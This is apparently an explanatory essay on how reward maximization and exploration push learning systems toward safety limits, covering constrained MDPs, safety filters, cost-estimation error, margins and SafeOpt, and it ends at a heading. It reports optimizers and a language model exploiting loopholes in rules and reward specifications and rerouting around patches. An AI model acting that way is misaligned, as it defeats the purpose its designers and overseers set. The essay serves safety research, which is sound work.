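# How exploration and optimization push learning systems against safety limits

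## Learners, limits and the claims to be tested

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, called an agent or learner, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training repeats this loop many times and adjusts the policy to make actions followed by high reward more likely. Engineers train robot controllers and game-playing programs this way, and AI companies use it on large language models, whose actions are pieces of text.

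Designers seldom want a system to pursue reward regardless of the consequences, so they add limits, such as a spending cap, a zone a robot must keep out of, or a rule written in plain language. People in AI safety often suspect that training leads learners to reach these limits and then find ways around them. This suspicion combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

A learner can find out what an action does only by trying it or by generalizing from similar actions. It exploits when it takes the action with the best estimated result, and explores when it takes one that looks worse in order to gain information. The simplest scheme, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action some small fraction of the time. Another, R-max, treats every untried option as excellent until the data show otherwise. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential research agenda, pointed out that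 neither scheme is designed to avoid danger. In a video game, a bad action loses only a few points, but Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, give the example of a factory arm learning to place objects, where some of its possible movements would damage the arm or injure a nearby worker.

The worry about limits entered the field through exploration. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012), García and Fernández asked how to avoid or at least minimize the damage that exploration causes, and tested an algorithm on tasks that included car parking and helicopter hovering. Their 2015 paper, *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, defined the wider field to include safety "during the learning and/or deployment processes" and sorted its methods into those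 that change what the learner optimizes and those that change how it explores. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described safe exploration as arguably the most studied problem on its list. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small test environments, also included safe exploration and explicitly required agents to respect constraints during the initial learning period. In most of this early work, the learner causes harm because it has no data about the danger. Some of the claims examined here go further and say that training leads the learner to a safety limit even when it has accurate information about where the limit is.

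### Four kinds of limit

In an expected-cost budget, every action carries a cost as well as a reward. The designer looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward J_r(π) among those whose expected cost J_c(π) is at most a threshold d. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. The slack, d − J_c(π), is the unspent part of the budget. A typical budget is 25, which *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses to compare methods on Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) makes explicit that such a budget restricts the average cost of an episode (one run of the task from start to finish) but does not limit the cost at any particular state. For example, a policy meets a budget of 25 exactly if three-quarters of its episodes cost nothing and the rest cost 100 each.

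A forbidden region is stricter, because it applies at every moment. Hamilton and colleagues write each condition as an inequality on the state of the system, such as that altitude minus some minimum altitude must never fall below zero. Staying out of the region usually requires keeping some distance from it. A car one meter from a wall and heading toward it at fifty has not hit it yet, but the driver can no longer avoid the crash. They therefore also define a smaller set of states, from which at least one action keeps the system within the permitted states. A learner must stay inside this smaller set. In the car example, the distance between the edge of the set and the wall depends on the car's speed.

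A safety filter is separate from the policy and keeps the system within a safe region by replacing any proposed action that would take it outside. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a robot helicopter with a hard-coded override that spins the propellers to gain altitude whenever the ground is too close. Some filters hand control to a cautious backup controller, and others change the proposed action as little as possible. With either kind, the policy may propose leaving the region at every step without a violation ever occurring, so a record without violations provides little information about the policy itself.

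The last kind of limit is a written rule. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built simulations from real regulations such as SEC Rule 10b5-1, which concerns share trading by company insiders. They restored the regulations to their form before regulators closed known loopholes. A language model then proposed strategies, and a simulator scored them. A written rule states its purpose only in part, so a strategy can comply with every sentence and still defeat that purpose. Written rules also have no obvious unit for measuring slack.

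### Three claims that need separate evidence

The boundary claim is that reward-maximizing training ends in policies that only just meet their limit. For the ideal case, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if every policy with the highest unrestricted reward exceeds the budget, the best permitted policy uses the whole budget. A limit that meets this condition is called active. Many limits are not active, and the theorem does not apply to them.

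*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) shows how to check whether a limit can be met and whether it changes anything. In one of its tasks, an algorithm selects a controller for each situation and must keep average overshoot within a budget. Average overshoot is about 2.0 cm when selection ignores the budget and about 0.44 cm when selection is as cautious as possible. A budget of 3 cm would therefore change nothing, one of 0.4 cm would be impossible to meet, and any budget between 0.44 and 2.0 cm reduces performance. Tightening the budget from 2 cm to 0.5 cm raises the lowest achievable loss from 0.116 to 0.292. The range is much wider in a heating task from the same paper, where discomfort is about 34.9 kelvin-hours a day without the limit and could be as low as about 0.01.

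Trained policies with almost no slack under an active limit would support the boundary claim, especially if their cost changed with the limit. Large slack that persisted after long training would be evidence against it. The evidence is already mixed, because Fan and colleagues report that standard gradient-based methods often settle short of the limit. Their algorithm corrects this with a term that raises the cost whenever the policy is below the limit, so runs of it that end at the limit are weak evidence about what reward alone would do.

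The sampling claim is that learners with an incentive to acquire information will sample near the limit during training. A learner could do this for most of its training and then settle in the interior, or it could finish at the limit without ever having explored there on purpose. The claim can be tested by comparing two learners with the same task and the same limit, only one of which has an exploration bonus, meaning extra reward for reaching states that are new to it or that it predicts badly. The claim gains support if the bonus leads to more visits near the limit and loses support if the extra visits scatter through the interior, as they might where the least familiar states lie well inside the safe region. Stray crossings by an epsilon-greedy learner are not evidence either way, because its random actions are not directed at gaining information.

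The rerouting claim is that when designers close a search's best route, the search will move to a similar route that is still open. If it is right, another unwanted behavior will appear after a patch, and it will resemble the old one. Both predictions would fail if scores fell after the patch to what honest performance earns and stayed there through much further training. Only the second would fail if a new unwanted behavior appeared but had nothing in common with the old one.

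Judging resemblance also requires a test, preferably one chosen before anyone looks at the results. Liu and colleagues have a language model judge whether a strategy exploits the same weakness that a given patch closes. On a sample of 100 pairs, the model agreed with the final human label 93 times. The two human annotators agreed with each other on only 83, so the test is usable but a little unreliable.

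### An adversary without intent

Security engineers plan for people who look for gaps in a defense, but optimization can produce behavior that gets through the same gaps even when no one is looking for them. The procedure generates candidate behaviors, scores them, discards or penalizes those that break the limit, and makes the high scorers more likely next time. If a remaining candidate scores well because of a gap, it becomes more likely just as any other high scorer would, and nothing in the loop has to represent the gap as a gap for this to happen.

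A safety limit is more likely to fail as a learner tries more candidates. Suppose one candidate in a thousand exploits some flaw in the limit, and the draws are independent. The chance that at least one of n candidates does so is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ, or about 63% for a thousand candidates and over 99% for five thousand. For this reason alone, a limit that held in a short test may fail in a long training run. Training also makes later candidates more likely to exploit the same flaw after each success.

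The regulatory experiment by Liu and colleagues comes close to a direct demonstration. The model was given the regulation, the scoring rubric and a list of patches so far, with no instruction to find loopholes. Over 32 historical settings, its strategies matched on average about 61% of the fixes that regulators had adopted. The same number of strategies sampled from the model without further training matched about 54%, so most of the discovery came from the number of attempts. Some of it may have come from the model's training data, since people had already written about these loopholes. That is less of a concern in the team's invented settings.

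The essay *AI safety mindset*, last updated in 2017, likens the strain on the designer of a very capable AI system to that on a cryptographer facing an intelligent opponent. The comparison suits the designer's job but describes the opponent less well. A human opponent such as a burglar has a motive, limited time and something to lose, so alarms and prison sentences can deter burglary even where the lock is poor. A bare optimizer responds to such deterrents only if someone includes them in the score. It also pushes against every limit at once from the first step of training, including limits that nobody thought of as defenses.

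A burglar is more dangerous than an optimizer in other ways, because a human attacker may do damage for its own sake or find a weakness and save it for later. An optimizer does not favor exploiting a gap unless doing so raises the score, and it cannot select a behavior that never appears among its candidates. The pressure ends when the search ends, so stopping early is a real defense, though it usually reduces performance. Some AI systems may turn out to pursue goals in a sense closer to the burglar's, but the argument here does not depend on that.

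### How to measure concentration near a limit

Finding a learner close to its limit proves little, because it might have ended up there anyway. Economists face the same problem with taxpayers. If people adjust their incomes to a tax threshold, more of them should report incomes right beside it than would without the threshold, an excess economists call bunching.

Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, examined American tax returns around incomes where the marginal rate changes. He found clear bunching at the first threshold of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low earners, but only among the self-employed, a pattern that a simple model of tax evasion can explain. He found some bunching where the first tax bracket begins and none at any other threshold. An incentive at a threshold evidently does not guarantee that people will cluster there.

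Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, used a sharper test from Pakistan, where the income tax applied a single rate to a person's whole income and the rate jumped at each threshold. A self-employed person whose income rose one rupee past 500,000 owed 12,500 rupees more. An earlier draft, *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012), describes the method. They sort taxpayers into narrow income bins, fit a smooth curve to the counts while leaving out the bins around the threshold, and use the curve to estimate how many people those bins would have held without the threshold. In the version of the study in Waseem's doctoral thesis, *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, the excess below the upper thresholds was 1.7 to 5.5 times the height of the no-threshold curve. Yet between 51% and 86%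 of people in the band just above each threshold did not respond, even though earning less would have left them better off. Kleven and Waseem attribute this to frictions such as inattention and the cost of adjusting. Training also has frictions, such as noisy gradients and early stopping, and these may explain why a learner has slack left.

The method applies quite directly to learners, and *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews its spread well beyond taxation. An experimenter trains the same learner many times with the limit and many times without it, then counts how many runs in each group end with a cost between d − ε and d, for some small ε chosen beforehand. The bunching is the excess count in the group trained with the limit.

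Experimenters who study learning systems have an advantage over economists who study taxpayers, because they can remove a limit and train the system again. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, criticize the use of bunching to infer how strongly people respond to taxes, since the inference relies on assumptions about an unobserved distribution of preferences.

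When a limit is active, however, the unrestricted runs may all end above d, so any run that complies must end lower. The open question is how much lower, and the best way to answer it is to move the limit. The same thesis by Waseem contains a case of this, with companies instead of individuals. A minimum tax created a threshold at reported profits of 1.43% of turnover, and the excess there was 4.44 times the height of the no-threshold curve. In 2008, when there was no minimum tax, the excess was 0.02. In 2010, a higher minimum tax put the threshold at 2.86%, and an excess of 2.05 appeared there. If learners' final costs shifted in the same way when the budget was moved, it would be hard to attribute the shift to anything but the budget.

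Two mistakes are still possible. The first is to credit a budget with a cluster it did not cause, which can happen when the budget is set at a cost where learners already tended to finish. Kleven and Waseem faced this problem in Pakistan, where tax thresholds sit at round numbers and many taxpayers report round numbers whatever the tax, so they had to separate the two effects. The second mistake is to measure slack at the wrong level. The policy described earlier, with three episodes that cost nothing and one that costs 100, averages exactly the budget of 25 and so has no slack on average, yet none of its episodes costs close to 25. For a forbidden region, the relevant quantity is the margin at each state, and for a filter it is the action that the policy proposed before the filter changed it. Hamilton and colleagues examine the latter by testing every trained policy with and without its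 filter, over ten random seeds. Written rules have no comparable distance to measure, so the measurement relies on judges.

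## Theory of reward maximization: why the best permitted policy often uses the whole limit

The boundary claim has its strongest support for expected-cost budgets, where it follows from a short proof. Besides the budget d, a CMDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Taking action a in state s yields a reward r(s, a) and a cost c(s, a). A discount factor γ slightly below 1 gives later steps less weight in J_r(π) and J_c(π).

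The proof describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, again with less weight on later steps. This table of frequencies is the policy's occupancy measure:

ρ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. Expected reward is a weighted sum of the entries, J_r(π) = Σ ρ_π(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ), and expected cost is the same sum with c in place of r. Any weighted average of two policies' tables is also the table of some policy. That policy's expected reward and expected cost are the same weighted averages of the two original policies' values.

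### The boundary theorem

Fan and colleagues prove their theorem for tasks with finitely many states and actions. It covers all stationary policies, which choose actions (possibly at random) based only on the current state. If some policy meets the budget and the limit is active, every best permitted policy has an expected cost of exactly d.

To see why, suppose that a best permitted policy π* has a cost below d, and let π_r be a policy with the highest unrestricted reward. Because the limit is active, π_r has a cost above d. Its reward must also be strictly higher than that of π*. If the two rewards were equal, π* would have the highest unrestricted reward and still meet the limit, which is impossible when the limit is active.

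Now mix the two, with weight w on π_r and 1 − w on π*. The mixture earns (1 − w)J_r(π*) + wJ_r(π_r), which is more than J_r(π*) for any w above zero. It costs (1 − w)J_c(π*) + wJ_c(π_r), which stays within the budget as long as

w ≤ (d − J_c(π*)) / (J_c(π_r) − J_c(π*)).

The right-hand side is positive because π* has slack. A small enough dose of π_r therefore produces a permitted policy that earns more than π*, so π* was not a best permitted policy after all. (One line of this proof in the main text of the paper has J_c where J_r belongs. The appendix has the correct version.)

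Suppose a delivery robot can follow a fast policy, with reward 10 and safety cost 40, or a slow policy, with reward 4 and safety cost 10. The limit on expected cost is 25. If the robot uses the fast policy with probability w and the slow policy otherwise, its expected reward is 4 + 6w and its expected cost is 10 + 30w. The largest permitted w is one half, which gives an expected reward of 7 and an expected cost of exactly 25. Any smaller w keeps the cost below the limit but gives less reward.

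The best permitted policy usually needs very little randomness to reach the budget exactly. *Efficient Inference and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dong and Lam, 2019) explains, drawing on earlier work, that a CMDP with one budget has an optimal policy that is deterministic except in at most one state, where it randomizes between two actions. For example, a robot might follow a fixed route except at one junction, where it takes a risky shortcut just often enough to bring the average cost up to the budget.

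### The price of a limit

In the robot example, moving from all slow to all fast adds 6 units of reward and 30 units of cost, so each extra unit of budget raises the best achievable reward by 0.2. This rate is called the limit's Lagrange multiplier. A designer who wants a safety margin of 3 can set the budget to 22 instead of 25, which lowers the best achievable reward from 7 to 6.4. Above a budget of 40 the multiplier is zero, because the robot is already moving fast all the time. In the controller-selection task described earlier, tightening the overshoot budget from 2 cm to 0.5 cm raises the loss by an average of about 0.12 units per centimeter.

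Designers often try to enforce a cost limit by subtracting a penalty of λ times the cost from the reward. If λ is exactly 0.2, driving fast scores 10 − 8 = 2 and driving slowly scores 4 − 2 = 2. Every mixture of the two also scores 2, so the penalty does not favor the mixture with a cost of 25. If λ is slightly lower, the robot does best by always driving fast, and if it is slightly higher, by always driving slowly. An algorithm that adjusts λ during training can therefore swing between exceeding the limit and staying below it, even though the best permitted policy has a cost exactly at the limit.

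Training changes a policy in small steps, so Fan and colleagues also derive a local version of the result. Let g_r and g_c be the gradients of reward and cost, the directions of parameter change that raise each one fastest. If the two point partly the same way and the slack below the cost limit is small, the policy can use a fraction β of that slack, stay within the limit, and gain about β × slack × ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖² in reward. The last factor is approximately the reward gained per unit of added cost. Where it is zero or negative, raising the cost in this way brings no gain, and a policy may settle well inside the limit.

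The amount of reward a learner would gain from a slightly looser limit also gives a rough idea of how much slack to expect after real training. When that gain is small, stopping a little short of the limit loses almost no reward, so noise or early stopping could easily leave the learner there. If the boundary claim is right, slack should generally be smaller under limits where the gain is larger.

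### Where the theorem does not apply

The simplest exception is a limit that does not bind. With a budget of 45, the robot drives fast all the time and leaves 5 units unused. A tie in reward can also leave part of the budget unused. If some careful policy earned 10 at a cost of only 20, it would match the fast policy's reward and leave 5 units of the 25-unit budget unused.

The theorem also holds only if the set of policies is rich enough. Suppose the robot must be either always fast or always slow. The fast policy exceeds the budget, so the best permitted choice is the slow one, which leaves a slack of 15 that further optimization can't reduce. Fan and colleagues' result carries over to a limited class, such as neural networks of a given size, only if the class contains a policy as good as the best permitted policy overall. Even then, training may stop at a local optimum below the limit.

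A CMDP can represent a forbidden region by assigning a cost of 1 to every step inside it and setting the cost limit to zero. Every permitted policy then uses the whole limit, because its total cost is exactly zero whether it passes a centimeter from the region or stays a kilometer away. The theorem holds, but it gives no information about distance. A learner will keep close to the region only if the rewarding states or the shortest routes lie near it, which depends on the task.

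Many algorithms add a bonus to the objective for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. Treat fast and slow as two actions in a one-step task, and let the learner maximize reward plus T times entropy. Without a budget, it drives fast with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−6/T)). At T = 12 this is about 0.62 and the expected cost is 28.7, so a budget of 30 would have no effect. At T = 6 the expected cost would be 31.9, and the same budget would bind. No entropy bonus, however large, brings the expected cost down to the original budget of 25, because the bonus only pulls the learner toward an even split, which has an expected cost of 25.

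Rewarding entropy can therefore move the unrestricted optimum inside the limit, but if that optimum is still outside, the best permitted policy still uses the whole limit. The mixing argument still holds because a mixture never has less entropy than the average of its parts. *Chance-Constrained Active Inference* (2021) contains a similar result for agents that plan by updating probability distributions and whose chance of leaving a safe region may be at most ε. This constraint has no effect if the unrestricted distribution already satisfies it. Otherwise, the solution rescales the distribution so that the chance of leaving is exactly ε.

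A logarithmic barrier does create slack. The learner maximizes J_r(π) + μ ln(d − J_c(π)), and the second term falls without bound as the slack, d − J_c(π), approaches zero. In the robot example, one more unit of cost adds 0.2 units of reward, and the barrier's marginal penalty is μ divided by the slack. The two are equal at the optimum, so the slack is 5μ. A barrier weight of μ = 0.6 keeps the robot 3 units inside its budget and lowers its reward to 6.4, as a fixed margin of 3 does. As μ approaches zero, the optimum moves back to the boundary.

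### Features that nobody limited

A budget of 25 holds the robot's cost at 25. Without a budget, the same optimization raises it to 40, the highest value available. Any feature that trades off against reward and has no limit of its own can also reach an extreme, including features the designer never thought about.

In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky (2016) turns this into a hypothesis about very capable AI systems. For most goals that people might write down, he expects the highest-scoring outcome to be an extreme that they would not recognize as what they meant. For example, Bill Hibbard suggested giving AIs the goal of making people smile. Yudkowsky replied that the best solution by that measure would be to fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces. The score depends on the number of faces and the goal does not mention their size, so making them smaller allows a higher score.

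In a short comment, *Of myths and moonshine*, Stuart Russell (2014) made the general point that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, each with a minimum value, and all of them draw on a shared resource. A machine maximizes a score that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. If the process settles down, every ignored attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute that counts, and improve the score.

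Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four may add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. A feed that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality sets those two at about 7.1 and the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1. The loss is moderate because the ignored attributes can fall only to zero. The paper also gives conditions under which the person's utility can become arbitrarily low if an ignored attribute can fall far enough.

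These results depend on the trade-off. If a variable is unconnected to the score, optimization does not push it toward an extreme or any other value. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to Russell, questions whether his remark is obviously true. The remark is likely to hold when maximization takes the variables in the objective to unusual values, but it may not when they only have to reach plausible ones.

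Yudkowsky argues that giving an agent a modest goal does not fully prevent extreme plans. Suppose an agent scores 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Pouring in four buckets might succeed with probability 99.9%. Building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron might raise this to 99.99%, so an agent that maximizes expected score prefers the helpers. If the agent instead accepts any plan with an expected score above 0.999, flooding the room is still acceptable, and any part of the planning process that ranks plans by some other measure may select it. He also expects that banning one extreme solution will lead to another, which is a form of the rerouting claim. These arguments concern hypothetical agents with very large sets of options. They are a good reason to check what a score leaves out, but they don't estimate how often trained systems reach such extremes.

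### What happens when the cost is an estimate

The robot's designer knew exactly how much of the limit each policy used. Real designers estimate this from data, and a policy that uses the whole limit according to the estimate has no room for error. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (Xue, Sun and Yurochkin, 2023) studies models trained to keep an average, measured on a data sample, within a limit. If the limit is active and the problem is smooth with a single optimum, the chance that the trained model breaks the true limit approaches one half as the sample grows. This is because the model ends up right at the estimated limit, and the estimate is about equally likely to be too high or too low. More data does shrink the typical violation, in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

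Whether such violations matter depends on their size, and in some problems tiny errors cause huge violations. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, tested this on 90 problems from NETLIB, a standard library of linear programs. A linear program maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums, and a CMDP takes this form when written in terms of occupancy measures. According to *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009), errors of only 0.01% in the uncertain coefficients made the supposedly optimal solutions to 13 of the 90 problems break some limit by more than 50%. In six of them the violation was over 100%, and in PILOT4 it reached 210,000%.

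One constraint of PILOT4, which the book examines in detail, shows how this can happen. At the optimum, a term of about 104,958 minus other terms of about 104,935 leaves 23.4, exactly the minimum the constraint requires. An error of 0.1% in the subtracted terms can amount to 105, or 4.5 times that minimum. When Ben-Tal and colleagues drew random errors of up to 0.1%, the solution broke the constraint half the time, as the symmetry argument predicts. The average violation was 125% of the required minimum. Most NETLIB problems were less fragile, so the study shows that severe failures are fairly common at such optima but far from universal.

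Choosing among many plans makes the problem worse. Suppose a plan has a true cost of 30, and a test measures its cost with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 5. The plan passes a limit of 25 if the error lowers the measured cost by at least 5, which happens with probability 0.16. Among 20 such plans with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.84²⁰, or about 0.97. The lowest of the 20 measurements averages about 20.7, well under the limit, even though every plan has a true cost of 30. If plans with higher true costs also tend to earn more reward, a search that picks the highest-reward plan among those that pass will favor these higher-cost plans.

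This happens only if the errors are at least partly independent. In the setting of Xue and colleagues, similar models share the same data and have nearly the same error, so the probability stays near one half. Testing the winner again on fresh data also helps a great deal. A plan with a true cost of 30 passes the new test with probability 0.16, no matter how many plans it was compared with in the first round.

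The same bias can arise inside a learning algorithm. Many safe reinforcement learning methods train a cost critic, a network that predicts the future cost of an action. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) point out in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that an algorithm that has exceeded its cost limit looks for actions with low predicted cost. Even if the critic's errors average zero, the action with the lowest prediction is likely to be one whose cost the critic underestimates. They compared predictions with true costs, computed by averaging over 1,000 episodes, for two established methods: constrained policy optimization (CPO), which solves a small constrained problem at each update, and PID Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty on cost. Both critics consistently underestimated costs. When Gao and colleagues added an extra cost near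 remembered unsafe states, violations during training fell sharply and reward stayed comparable. This suggests that low predictions cause some of the violations, although the extra cost would probably reduce violations even with an accurate critic.

### Margins and what they cost in reward

The usual remedy is to aim for less than the limit. Ben-Tal and colleagues give the example of railroad bridges, where engineers usually add 30 to 50% to safety-related dimensions such as the thickness of bars. When the size of the error is known, designers can choose the margin more precisely. Xue and colleagues discuss requiring the estimated cost plus z standard errors to stay within the limit, where z depends on the acceptable chance of a violation. For a 5% chance, z is about 1.64.

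Suppose the robot's designer measures its cost once, with a standard deviation of 5. The margin is then 8.2, and at 0.2 units of reward per unit of margin, it reduces reward by about 1.6. If the designer averages 100 independent measurements, the standard error falls to 0.5 and the margin reduces reward by only 0.16. Better measurement can therefore recover much of the reward lost to a margin. A margin sized for one plan may be too small for a search over many. In the example with 20 plans, testing against a threshold of 20 instead of 25 leaves a 37% chance that at least one bad plan passes. A threshold of 15 lowers this to about 3%, but that margin of 10 would reduce the robot's reward by 2 units.

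For linear programs, a robust solution, meaning one that remains permitted for every error within a stated range, is often almost as good as the standard optimum. Ben-Tal and colleagues report that protection against errors of 0.1% worsened the objective by less than 1% in every NETLIB problem. *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) describes a case where the loss appears larger, an antenna of 40 rings designed to suppress signals from unwanted directions. On paper, the standard optimum had a peak unwanted sensitivity of 0.018 and the robust design had one of 0.065. With errors of 0.1% in the ring weights, however, the standard design's peak rose to between 97 and 536, while the robust design's stayed near 0.07 even with errors of 2%. The robust design's higher sensitivity on paper is not a real loss, because nobody could have built an antenna that achieved 0.018.

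In reinforcement learning, the effect of a margin also depends on the algorithm. *AutoCost* (2023) used budgets below zero to try to eliminate violations. With a budget of −1.0, CPO had no violations, but its reward dropped significantly. PPO-Lagrangian, which enforces the budget through an adjustable penalty, behaved much as it did with a budget of zero.

Some algorithms keep a margin by limiting the length of each step. In *Safe Primal-Dual Optimization with a Single Smooth Constraint* (2025), the search begins strictly inside the limit. Each step is at most the estimated slack divided by a bound on how fast the constraint value can change, so no single step can cross the limit if the estimate is accurate. The steps get shorter as the search approaches the limit. The search stops when the slack multiplied by the constraint's Lagrange multiplier is close to zero, which means either that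 almost no slack remains or that using the rest would add almost no reward.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives guarantees for learners that start without knowing the rewards, the costs or the effects of actions. The paper's first algorithm, OptPess-LP, needs one policy already known to cost less than the budget. It repeats this policy until it has enough data to consider others. It then estimates rewards optimistically and costs pessimistically, adding an allowance for uncertainty that shrinks as an action is tried more often. In each episode, it runs the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the budget. With high probability, it never runs a policy whose expected cost exceeds the budget.

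The guarantee reduces the reward earned during learning. The analysis measures this loss as regret, the total shortfall against the best permitted policy. Over K episodes, regret grows roughly as √K, as it does for earlier algorithms that allow violations to grow at the same rate. However, the guarantee adds a factor to the regret bound that includes 1/(d − c⁰), where d is the cost limit and c⁰ is the cost of the known safe policy. This factor is larger when the safe policy is close to the limit, because the learner then has little room to try other policies. If the limit is 25 and the safe policy's cost is 10, the gap is 15. If its cost is 22, the gap is 3, and the main term of the regret bound is five times as large.

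Their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, needs to know that a safe policy exists and how much of the limit that policy uses, but not the policy itself. It subtracts a margin from the limit and shrinks the margin as it collects data. It may break the limit in early episodes, but the total excess stays below a constant however long training continues.

Reversing the mixing argument bounds the reward lost to a margin ε. A mixture that gives the known safe policy a weight of ε/(d − c⁰) and the best permitted policy the rest stays at least ε below the limit. For the robot, the margin is 3 and the gap d − c⁰ is 15, so the slow policy gets a weight of one fifth. The mixture has a cost of 22 and a reward of 6.4, which is the same loss of 0.6 calculated from the price. In general, the loss is at most εH/(d − c⁰) per episode, where H is the number of steps and each step earns at most 1.

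Neither algorithm keeps its margin permanently. Regret that grows as √K means the average shortfall per episode tends to zero. If the budget is active, the average slack must also tend to zero, because a policy that keeps leaving budget unused would keep losing reward. For example, a robot policy within 0.1 of the best permitted reward can have at most 0.5 units of slack. So even a learner that never exceeds its budget will end up close to it if it keeps improving.

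## Theory of exploration: why reducing uncertainty leads to the edge of the known safe region

A learner can approach a safety limit even when it gets no reward for doing so. If it has to locate the limit, it learns most from choices whose safety it can't yet predict, and many of these lie near the limit. The sampling claim rests on this idea, which comes from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the learner picks its own training examples.

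Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, named the simplest version uncertainty sampling. Their program learned to recognize news stories on a given subject from the titles alone. In each round, it estimated the probability that each unlabeled story was on that subject. It then requested labels for four titles, the two with probabilities closest above 0.5 and the two closest below. On Associated Press stories, this reduced the number of labels needed for a given level of performance by a factor of up to 500.

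A learner gains little information from an answer it can already predict. If the answer is yes with probability p, it carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information on average, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.08 bits at p = 0.99. Where p changes gradually from one category to the other, the most informative examples lie along the boundary between them. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) illustrates this with 400 points in two clusters. A classifier trained on 30 random points was 70% accurate, while one trained on 30 points chosen by uncertainty sampling, which were concentrated near the dividing line, was 90% accurate. However, p may also be near 0.5 only because the learner has no data about a region, and that region may be far from any boundary.

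Uncertainty sampling is dangerous when the two categories are "safe" and "unsafe". A choice with a 0.5 probability of being safe is unsafe half the time, and labeling a robot's action usually requires running it. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) points out that methods designed to find where a function crosses a threshold generally sample on both sides of it. A learner that must never try anything unsafe can sample only on the safe side, and it doesn't know in advance where that side ends.

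### One step of SafeOpt

Sui and colleagues designed an algorithm called SafeOpt for this problem. Each choice x has an unknown score f(x), and each trial gives a noisy measurement of it. SafeOpt looks for the highest score, but it must never try a choice that scores below a threshold h. One of their applications is electrical stimulation of an injured spinal cord, where a good setting helps recovery and a bad one can cause pain. SafeOpt starts with at least one choice known to be safe.

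SafeOpt models f as a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every choice x an estimated score μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) that is smaller near choices already tried. It computes the interval μ(x) ± √β σ(x), where β sets the level of confidence, and keeps only the part that lies within all earlier intervals for the same choice, so the intervals never widen. The ends of the remaining interval are the lower bound ℓ(x) and the upper bound u(x).

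SafeOpt also assumes that f changes by at most L per unit of distance, a property called Lipschitz continuity. A safe choice x′ can therefore vouch for its neighbors. A choice x joins the known safe set, the choices the learner can certify from its data so far, if some x′ already in the set satisfies

ℓ(x′) − L · d(x′, x) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between the two. SafeOpt then looks for two kinds of choice within the known safe set. An expander is a choice that could certify something new if its score turned out to be as high as its upper bound, so the same inequality holds for some uncertified choice with u in place of ℓ. A maximizer is a choice that might be the best, because its upper bound is at least as high as every lower bound in the set. Among all expanders and maximizers, SafeOpt tries the one with the widest interval.

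Suppose a device has settings numbered 0 to 10, its score must be at least 4, and the score changes by at most 2 from one setting to the next. Settings 4, 5 and 6 are known to be safe. After some trials, the lower bound on the score at setting 4 has risen to 6.5. Setting 3 must then score at least 4.5, so it joins the known safe set. Setting 2 is guaranteed only 2.5, so it stays out. Setting 7 also stays out, because the lower bound of 5.8 at setting 6 guarantees it only 3.8, just below the required 4.

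| Setting | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width | Expander | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 2.2 | yes | no |
| 4 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 0.4 | no | no |
| 5 | 7.0 | 7.9 | 0.9 | no | yes |
| 6 | 5.8 | 7.8 | 2.0 | yes | yes |

SafeOpt tries setting 3, which can't be the best because it scores at most 6.8 and setting 5 scores at least 7.0. SafeOpt chooses it because it is an expander (a score of 6.8 would guarantee 4.8 at setting 2) and its interval is the widest. If the trial narrows the interval to between 6.1 and 6.7, setting 2 is guaranteed 4.1 and joins the safe set. If it narrows to between 5.0 and 5.6, setting 3 is no longer an expander, and SafeOpt will never certify setting 2, even if that setting's true score is 5, which is safe.

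### The certified edge and the true limit

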